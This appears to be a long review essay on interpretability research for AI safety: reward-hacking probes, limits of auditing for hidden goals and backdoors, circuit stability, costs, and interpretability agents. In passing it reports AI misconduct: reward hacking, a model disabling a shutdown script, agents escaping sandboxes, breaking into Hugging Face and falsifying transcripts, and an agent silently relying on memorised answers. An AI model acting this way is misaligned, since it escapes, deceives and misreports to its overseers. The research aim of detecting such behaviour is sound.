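A probe takes far less computation to run, because it applies a simple calculation to activations the model has already computed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, such as by stealing the answers to a test or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for agents, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs. These figures cover a wide range of behavior, including copying a remembered solution when the model should have solved the problem itself.

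Goodfire found the signal by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To see whether the direction had a broader meaning, the researchers looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. The direction therefore seems to represent something like gaming a measure, rather than just a quirk of the code examples. However, neither text was written by a model while it was cheating. A probe on this direction might also respond when a model processes text about cheating or reasons about it without actually cheating.

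The probes caught some cases that a second model missed when reading the first model's written reasoning, and they worked on data quite different from their training data. Speed also matters because there can be far more transcripts than people could read. Goodfire notes that one recent investigation at Anthropic involved 481 million. A probe can monitor a task as it runs, which allows developers to stop the task.

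A signal that accompanies a behavior does not necessarily help cause it, as with the rhymes that Ma and Rui's probe could read in Llama. So although the title says that models "know" when they are reward hacking, the signal may not contribute to the hacking. This may not matter for a monitor, whose alarm is useful as long as it tends to go off when the model cheats. It would matter to someone who wanted to explain the cheating, or to remove the cheating by deleting the signal.

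### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

The *Fact Finding* team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now works on problems that bear directly on AI safety and measures its progress on proxy tasks, such as finding a planted objective.

One reason was disappointing progress. Google DeepMind's team lists several obstacles that showed little sign of going away: sparse autoencoders still reproduce activations with significant errors, features are spread across neurons and layers, and self-repair prevents ablations from giving clean results. Researchers have built some models that are easier to interpret, but the team saw no sign that doing so would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

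Newer models could also recognize tests, cheat on tasks and apparently scheme, which made them more relevant to study than GPT-2. But these behaviors often involve long written reasoning and many actions, which methods developed for single tokens don't handle well.

The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the error of sparse autoencoders while keeping few features active, but it was never clear whether a somewhat smaller error made a model easier to understand. Practical tests were more informative. For instance, the team had expected probes built on autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

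Meanwhile, simpler methods were solving real problems. In one of the team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work through a series of math problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. To check whether this was self-preservation, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations. They found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the math, it always complied.

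The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five years. It doesn't think others should abandon ambitious reverse engineering, which it calls one bet among several and can't rule out. But it wants the results judged by what they make possible on practical tasks.

### Why Anthropic's team followed

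A year later Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs and the line-breaking study, reported a similar shift (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

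Reading what models write may stop being enough to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The need for monitors that read activations becomes more urgent as models write out less of their reasoning.

The second is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in the real world, attacking people and computer systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey says investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act that way. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, which requires research on how models generalize.

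The two teams arrived at similar priorities for different reasons. In its statement, the Google DeepMind team emphasized that complete reverse engineering remained far out of reach, while the Anthropic team's reasons concern work that must be done before then. The Anthropic team is also continuing some basic research into how models think, at levels of description other than individual parts.

### Whether partial tools can clear a model

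Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, doesn't expect interpretability to find deceptive AI reliably. He presented the team's plans in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and a companion piece from Google DeepMind describes the field's methods as good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". Auditors can show that a particular act was deceptive with enough evidence about that act, but to show that a model isn't deceptive, they would have to rule out deception in every situation and every part of the model, including the parts their tools can't describe. The team therefore aims to incriminate or exonerate a model in specific cases and has given up on proving that it is aligned in general.

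Even this narrower task can be hard. Auditors can repeat the experiment when a model misbehaves often, but the bad actions of a model that schemes rarely and avoids detection may look much like occasional mistakes.

The audits support Nanda's view. An NLA that explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a model's activations could miss a hidden goal, which might account for very little of the remaining variance. The planted objective was visible at one layer and mostly invisible at another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor might not be able to describe the phrase that triggers its bad behavior, even if other methods could detect it.

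Behavioral tests have the same weakness. Some developers try to make models forget hazardous knowledge and then test whether it is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Analyzing individual neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden. So a partial tool can sometimes reveal that a safety assurance is false, even if it can't establish that a model is safe.

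A full mechanism for a single behavior wouldn't rule out hidden goals either. It could fully explain how Opus handles a surprising tool result without revealing a goal that affects only its answers on chemistry tests. To rule out hidden goals through mechanisms, researchers would have to explain nearly everything the model does. They are far from that, since even the name-choosing circuit, which reproduced the average behavior well, missed the effect of mentioning a bone or a set of keys.

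### What a full mechanism would have added

Partial tools explained why a behavior arose better than one might expect. For the answers in Russian, the useful explanation was a set of bad training examples. A circuit leading from clues about the user to Russian words would have shown how the model switched languages, but auditors would still have had to find those examples to fix the problem.

Knowing more of the mechanism would have helped with Sonnet 4.5. If researchers had known how "this is a test" affected its choices, they could have checked whether the steering vector blocked that influence or caused misbehavior in some other way. They wouldn't have needed to explain everything Sonnet did in the test. Similarly, in the arithmetic case, the attribution graph supplied one piece of the mechanism, the competition between 491 and 492, and this was enough to check the NLA's account.

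Auditors could identify the planted objective without knowing which of the model's odd answers came from it and which were separate habits, a distinction that Lindsey and colleagues had begun to draw. A developer deciding how to retrain the model would want to know this, since removing one habit might leave the objective intact.

None of the audits described here had to work out a complete mechanism to reach its main finding. But we mostly hear about audits that found something, and an audit that missed a hidden goal would look the same as an audit of a model without one.

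In at least one serious case, the investigators couldn't use even the simple tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published reports. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could steer it or train a probe on it.

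## Whether a circuit found once holds for other inputs, tasks and models

An auditor who found the circuit for some kind of deception would want to reuse it on conversations with different wording, on related behaviors, and on the developer's next model. Researchers have tested how far circuits for simpler behaviors carry over in these ways. The results depend on whether one hopes to reuse the list of components, the description of what each one does, or the algorithm they carry out together.

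### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying unrelated words. Each input contains five random words, a sixth word to remember, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band in the training data, and a fifth mixed the bands. The rule for the right answer was the same in all five. For each model and condition, the researchers ran ACDC, the program that deletes connections that barely matter, three times on fresh data, which gave 75 circuits.

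To compare two circuits A and B, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60, for example, have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. Circuits for the same band were slightly more alike than circuits for different bands, and in all but the smallest model the circuits for rare words were larger. In the largest model, circuits for rare words also did better on common words (92.1 percent accuracy) than circuits for common words did on rare ones (71.7 percent). These results alone would make it reasonable to conclude that the models have partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

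The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections that all five conditions share, added the connections found for only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose. Connections specialized for rare words should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and 73.3 points on the others, so 97 percent of the benefit carried over to other bands. The figure was 81 percent in the smallest model, though that model performed poorly on the task. The band-specific connections couldn't do the task at all by themselves.

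They also took the last-position activations from one input and inserted them into the model's run on another input, from either the same band or a different one. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the bands matched.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization. They attribute it to the model having several routes that can carry the same information, so that small differences in the data change which ones ACDC deletes. Repeating the search on the same band had a similar effect. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three runs, yet each run's circuit did about as well on the other runs' data as on its own.

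A common way of scoring circuits can make a circuit look nearly complete when most of its connections are missing. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections once the component is in the circuit, including those the search deleted. In the largest model, the shared connections scored 85 percentage points higher in accuracy with this method than in a test that kept only the selected connections.

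The researchers couldn't confirm that their tests would detect two mechanisms, because they couldn't construct a case in which a model uses two for this task. They tried a version that required copying backward, but the model they used got none of the examples right.

### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

In the Pythia study, different circuits did the same computation. Researchers could also find incompatible accounts of the computation itself that all pass their tests, which would be more troubling. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such accounts in networks small enough to check every candidate.

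One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to break this down into steps, for instance:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers match its neurons to the algorithm's intermediate steps. They change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on this network, and each matched perfectly in more than one place. They also tried first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting the neurons. Many different parts computed the function without error, and each part had several interpretations that fit.

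How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations could be acceptable as long as each lets people predict or control the network. A network with two true-or-false inputs has only four cases to predict, so rival explanations of the trained network must give the same answers. Two explanations of a language model could give the same predictions for every prompt in a study but different ones for new prompts, which are the ones an auditor would need to predict.

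Three of the same researchers, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), later treated circuit searches as a statistical problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. A search scores each connection by how much patching it changes the result on one prompt, averages the scores over many prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest average effects. The researchers calculated the scores exactly for the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small and found that the scores varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. The average therefore depends on which prompts are sampled, and a small difference in it can change which connections pass the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.10, a connection that averages 0.11 on one sample and 0.09 on another will be in the first circuit but not the second.

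Researchers tested how stable circuits are in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters each. They drew 100 new samples from each data set, paraphrased the prompts, and varied the search settings. Nearly every kind of change produced very different circuits. They recommend routinely reporting this variation, as pollsters report a margin of error.

### When the right name comes second

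Some of the variation between prompts may be real. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence in the name-choosing task. Their method asks why a head attends from one token to another. If x is the vector at the attending position and y the vector at the other, the attention score before normalization is

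score = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

where uₖ and vₖ are pairs of directions in the head's weights and σₖ is the strength of each pair. What an earlier component writes along one of these directions is called a signal. The program removes the most important signals until the head stops attending to that token, then does the same for the attention heads that sent them. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

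In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", or second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The 15 different wordings made little further difference. In a Pythia model of similar size, the circuits fell into many small groups according to the wording instead of the name order.

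The name mover 9.9 copies the answer in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but it relies on different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal doesn't help, and 9.9 relies on signals with vaguer labels about repeated or parallel structure. These labels are only suggestive, because the share that fitted texts where the signal was strong better than random texts was 63 percent in GPT-2 small and only 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

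Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that nobody tested whether a circuit from one of these groups would work on the other, so part of the difference could again be spurious. A real difference still seems more likely, because reversing the names changes the problem and the signals that reached head 9.9 pointed in partly opposite directions. Only a transfer test could confirm it.

The same heads can also work on new inputs where the explanation of what they do doesn't hold. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tested the 26 name-choosing heads on sentences that repeat both names. The heads still worked, although the published explanation implies that they should fail.

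Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model called mGPT. The model used many of the same components in every language, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Circuits for closely related languages were more alike, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### From names to colors

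In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether the name-choosing circuit is also used for other tasks. They compared it with the circuit for a task in which the prompt lists objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the pencil's color. GPT-2 Small did badly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after first confirming that it chooses names in much the same way as GPT-2 Small.

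Each circuit consists of the most important 2 percent of heads for its task. Together, the two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, and 25 of them (78 percent) are in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word (the name, or "pencil") and others copy a word to the output. The circuits differ mainly in what happens between these steps. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in the color task, three "content gatherer" heads, similar to those in Chinchilla, point the copying heads toward the object in the question.

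GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colors but picked the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colors, so they didn't help rule any out. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the later heads changed as expected from the circuit for the name task.

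That result is stronger evidence than the 78 percent overlap, because the researchers used an explanation from one task to repair the model's performance on another. Not every pair of tasks overlaps this much, though. Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing a range of years has essentially no heads in common with the one for names.

### Parts that every task needs

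Two tasks can also share components because the model needs those components for nearly everything, not because the tasks use the same algorithm. To distinguish these cases, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the consistency and specificity of circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were addition, logic puzzles, choosing names, multiple-choice questions about colors, easy science questions and hard science questions.

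For each of 1,000 examples i of a task, they scored every component and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit S contains the components that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is then

reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. Components A, B and C each appear in at least half of the circuits, so they form S. Members of S make up three quarters of each of the first two circuits and half of the third, for an average reuse of 67 percent.

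Next, Li and Subramani removed S and compared the damage with that from removing an equally large random set of the same types of component:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

For specificity, they compared the damage from removing the task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop from removing its own circuit − average drop from removing another task's circuit

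A hypothetical model is right 90 percent of the time, 65 percent without the random set and 20 percent without S. The necessity is (65 − 20) / 90, or 0.5, so S clearly matters. Removing S lowers accuracy by 70 points, but if removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 68, the gap is only 2 points. S would then pass the usual test, but we would learn almost nothing from it about this task in particular.

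The real results for heads and MLP blocks looked much like this. Li and Subramani repeated everything with single neurons from the MLP blocks, and used EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
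| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur from example to example but aren't specific to their task, whereas circuits made of neurons are task-specific but share few neurons across examples. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

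The choice of method also affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

Part of the overlap arises because the researchers built each circuit from the top 10 percent of components. In the Gemma models, that is 24 components, and nearly all of them were MLP blocks. These models have only 26 MLP blocks, so any two such circuits must overlap heavily, and the ones for logic puzzles and choosing names were identical. But this can't fully explain the overlap, because the Llama and Qwen circuits contained many attention heads, yet their specificity gaps under EAP-IG were also close to zero.

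In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when no other token is relevant to their function. Another attended to whatever the task was about: digits in addition, "true" and "false" in logic puzzles, and names in the name task. Such a head is useful in any task, so finding it in a circuit doesn't reveal which algorithm the model is using.

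In Gemma 2 2B, features from a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons. In the name task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 percent, while removing each example's own most important features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

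They see their results as a warning about studies that infer a shared algorithm from shared components. The warning applies to Merullo and colleagues' 78 percent, but applies less to their repair of the color task, which depended on what particular heads do. Addition was also an exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced its accuracy by 95 percent, compared with 25 percent for the other tasks. All six tasks are short, and larger models may have room for more separate circuits.

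### The same steps with different heads

Different attention heads can take over the same job as a model trains. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model remained good at the task.

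To find out whether the algorithm had survived, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing on that information, and raising the right name's score or lowering the wrong one's. For each step they used path patching to calculate

share explained = effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step / effect of ablating all heads that could contribute to it

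The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step. They stayed fairly steady through training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Since a share of 50 percent leaves half to other heads, these results show that the main steps persist, but not that the whole mechanism does. The circuits also differed slightly between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while larger ones did.

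Some heads kept their function across models but had the opposite effect on the answer. Copy-suppression heads lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models they lower the wrong name's score, which helps the model answer correctly. Merullo and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-2 Medium, where a head of this type was the most important single contributor to the right answer. An auditor who carried over the label "negative name mover" from GPT-2 small would have expected that head to work against the right answer.

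Li and Subramani's results are less reassuring for another model, OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens and then went through a shorter stage on selected data. They extracted a new circuit at each of ten points in training. During most of training, the components that recurred in nearly all examples of the name task had a necessity of 50 to 70 percent. After the final stage, this fell to between 9 and 13 percent. A short period of extra training had made these shared components much less important, though the algorithm may have survived in components that vary more between examples.

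Tigges and colleagues studied simple tasks in one family of models trained on the same data. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, could give different results. The rhyme studies give some support to this, since large models from different families differed in whether they used the line break to carry information about the rhyme.

### Starting work on a new model

An auditor with a circuit from an older model can treat the circuit's algorithm as a hypothesis about the new model, but has to find the components again. Tigges and colleagues looked for attention heads that behaved as expected, such as by copying what they attend to, and whose ablation hurt the model's performance. This is easier than starting from nothing, because the auditor knows which roles to look for.

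Circuit searches need more checks than most studies have used. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and scoring only those. Researchers should also test two circuits on each other's inputs before concluding that they are different mechanisms. Li and Subramani's comparison adds a control, which is to check that removing a supposed deception circuit damages deception more than removing an addition circuit does. If it doesn't, the supposed deception circuit may consist mostly of parts the model needs for any answer, and deleting it would be a poor way to make the model honest.

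Failing to find the old circuit in a new model would be weak evidence that the behavior is gone, since the model could produce it with a different circuit. Finding familiar parts would be weak evidence that the behavior is there, because the parts that carry over most reliably, such as attention heads that copy words or detect repetition, are general-purpose and an honest model uses them too.

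## What the work costs and how much of it AI agents can do

Few circuit studies report how many hours they took. The clearest figure comes from Anthropic, which wrote in March 2025 that understanding the attribution graph for one prompt took "a few hours of human effort", even when the prompt had only tens of words. Those hours were spent interpreting a finished graph and don't include training the transcoder or building the software. The collection of case studies by Lindsey and colleagues has 27 authors.

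Harder targets take longer. The *Fact Finding* team spent six or seven months on how one model recalls which sport an athlete plays and still had no explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write that earlier circuit analyses usually took a lot of time and several researchers.

Few people do this work. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers but gives no method for the figure. The estimate covers a broad field, including research on auditing agents, and two of the best-known teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now give complete explanations a lower priority. The number of people trying to explain whole behaviors is therefore probably smaller.

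### From a short prompt to a long transcript

An auditor would want to explain what an agent did over a whole task. To see what Anthropic's figure implies for that, take three hours for a prompt of 30 words, and assume that the agent's transcript has 50,000 words. If the effort grows in proportion to length, then

hours = 3 × 50,000 / 30 = 5,000

Five thousand hours is almost three years of work for someone who works 1,800 hours a year. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had about 1,300 transcripts and six days. At 5,000 hours each, those transcripts would take 6.5 million hours, or 18 years for 200 full-time researchers.

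The result depends heavily on the assumption about how effort grows:

| Assumption | Hours for one transcript |
|---|---|
| Effort grows in proportion to length | 5,000 |
| Effort grows with the square of length | 8.3 million |
| Only 20 decisions need explaining, at three hours each | 60 |

The work could grow with the square of the text's length because each token can draw on every earlier one, and any of those pairs might matter. Most won't, and a program can discard them, so the work should take well under 8.3 million hours.

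The last row better reflects what auditors need, because an attribution graph explains one output token and hardly anyone wants an explanation of every token in a transcript. Auditors could first find the few places where the agent's course was decided, much as Merrill and Srivastava located commitment points by sampling continuations. But three hours per decision is optimistic when the decision may depend on something the agent read 30,000 words earlier. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts, so each useful explanation could take up to four times as much work. However, features recur, so a label from one part of the transcript can save time in the next.

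Even at 60 hours each, explaining the 1,300 transcripts would take about 43 working years. Auditors would have to either automate much of the work or choose which transcripts to explain, as well as which decisions.

### Searching for the circuit

Barez and colleagues note that automated interpretability assumes manual analysis is the bottleneck. For localization, this was largely true. Tracing the name-choosing circuit by hand meant running a round of patching, studying the heads it turned up, and deciding where to patch next. ACDC replaces those decisions with a loop:

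1. Start with the complete graph and choose a threshold.
2. Beginning at the output and working backward, take one edge and replace what it carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt.
3. Run the model. If its output changes by less than the threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move on to the next edge, and stop after testing every edge that can still affect the output.

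A lower threshold gives a larger circuit. The loop is simple but slow, because each test requires a run of the model. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) applied it to ten behaviors in GPT-2 small, which took about 3,400 to 19,900 runs per behavior.

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating what patching would do:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the model's score changes as the activation moves away from its clean value. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slopes for all edges.

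Attribution patching gives a wrong estimate when the slope at the clean activation isn't typical of the slopes between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose a score equals an activation up to 1, then stays at 1. The clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0. Patching would lower the score from 1 to 0, but attribution patching predicts no effect because the slope at 3 is zero. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version, averages the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. With six evenly spaced points, two fall where the slope is 1 and four where it is zero, so the average is 1/3. The estimate is then (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which matches the true change.

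In real networks, EAP-IG's scores correlate only weakly with the edges' true effects, according to an analysis by its developers that Khadka cites. Different search methods also often return different circuits for the same task.

Researchers can compare search methods on MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes MIB's two scores for circuits as measures derived from faithfulness to the full model. A method can therefore do well at localization on MIB even if no one knows what any component in its circuits computes.

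### A search policy that carries over

ACDC and EAP-IG start from scratch for every new behavior. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train one network, called the policy, to choose which edges to cut for twelve behaviors in GPT-2 small. The behaviors were four variants of each of three tasks: choosing the right name, completing a range of years, and filling in the documentation of a Python function. For each behavior, EAP-IG first reduced the graph from about 32,000 edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. The policy could then cut up to 30 edges at a time, cut every edge leaving one component, or stop.

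Training rewarded every increase in

w × (1 − edges kept / 3,000) − λ × (shortfall in faithfulness)

where w and λ are fixed weights. The shortfall is zero as long as the circuit meets its target, and λ is large, so the policy learns to shrink the circuit without letting faithfulness drop much below that target. Faithfulness here is 1 when the circuit's predictions match the model's and 0 when they are no better than with every edge cut.

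Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven new behaviors. On four of them, its circuits scored between 0.83 and 0.87. After brief extra training on each behavior, all seven circuits reached at least 0.89. Where earlier studies had named the important components, the circuits contained most or all of them.

The table gives the number of edges each method needed for a faithfulness of 0.9. Scores in parentheses mark circuits that fell short.

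| Behavior | ACDC | EAP-IG | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of years | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Right name | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Never reached | 290 |
| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC's circuits were the smallest on nine of the ten behaviors that Khadka compared. But the policy did learn something beyond the EAP-IG ranking. A circuit of the same size built from the top of that ranking would have left out 30 to 50 percent of the edges the policy kept, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviors.

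Khadka does not claim that the policy saves computing power. Applying it takes about 2,500 runs per behavior, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000. The policy would have to search roughly 100 behaviors before its total fell below ACDC's. The extra training adds 40,000 runs for each new behavior, and with that included the policy always takes more runs than ACDC.

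Automating the search doesn't help much when the computation is spread over half the graph. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because the policy would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges to find a faithful circuit. ACDC also gave no faithful circuit for capital cities at any threshold that Khadka tried, and *Fact Finding* similarly found no compact account of how Pythia recalls a sport.

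### Agents and published circuits

Explaining the components is harder to automate than finding them, because no simple score shows whether an explanation is right. Haklay and colleagues tried comparing an agent's explanations with published ones. They built the agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already analyzed, including those for choosing names and colors. It received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, so it did not have to find them.

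For each component, the agent looked at its latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could inspect attention, write its own prompts, patch activations, and convert intermediate activations into word predictions. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. The researchers repeated the analysis three times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, about 14 per component each time. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether each description matched the one in the original study.

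Both the groups and the descriptions often agreed with the published ones. But a much simpler system did about as well overall. It gave the same Claude model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, without letting it run more experiments.

The agent's experiments may still have been useful. In the name task, it tried sentences in which both people do something, to see whether a head's behavior depended on only one of them acting. A researcher would want to know the answer, but the evaluation counted only the final description. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports a more favorable result for repeated experiments, but for labels of single features instead of circuits. A refined label ranked above the original one-shot label for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending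 on the model that wrote the labels. However, each feature could have four refined labels competing with one original. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80 percent of the time.

The published explanations were also an unreliable standard for grading agents. Tigges and colleagues had labeled head 2.6 in a small Pythia model a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

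Another problem was that Claude Opus 4.1 remembered published results. When asked about the name-choosing circuit, it listed the circuit's heads and their roles without any experiments. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and gave imperfect answers, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that it knew the circuit. For a task it didn't openly recognize, it could still guess a plausible algorithm close to the published one.

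To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the results it received:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's descriptions got much worse once α passed 0.7, so it was using the evidence. Below 0.7 they hardly changed, either because memory made up for the noise or because enough of the original pattern survived for Claude to recognize it.

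### Checking groups of heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights that control where a head attends, then separately the weights that control what it copies, and used the average change in the output as the distance between the two heads. A grouping is good if heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For one head,

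s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. For example, distances of 0.2 within the group and 0.4 to the nearest other group give a score of 0.5. A negative score suggests that the head belongs elsewhere.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, random groups averaged −0.28, the one-shot system's groups −0.08, the agent's 0.03 and the experts' published groups 0.21. This was the highest score for published groups in any of the five circuits tested. By this measure, even the experts' groups are only loosely separated, perhaps because heads with the same label differ more than the label suggests, or because swapping weights is a crude test. The test takes little compute, and on four of the five circuits, groupings that scored better also tended to agree more with the experts'. But it doesn't test whether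 the description of a group is true.

### Circuits with a known answer

Khan and colleagues avoided disputed and memorized answers by using 84 small transformers whose circuits were known in advance. Other researchers had built these networks by translating short programs into transformer weights, then retraining the networks to make the weights look more natural while keeping the circuit the same. One network calculates what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". Its MLP block detects each "x", and an attention head averages the results.

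The circuits contain 163 components, usually one or two per network. Khan and colleagues again gave the agent the localized circuit. Their system, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests that hypothesis by writing and running code that intervenes on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three times. It then gives each component one of five role tags, describes what the component does, and works out what task the whole circuit performs.

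| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Description score | Correct tasks | Code that ran | Test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
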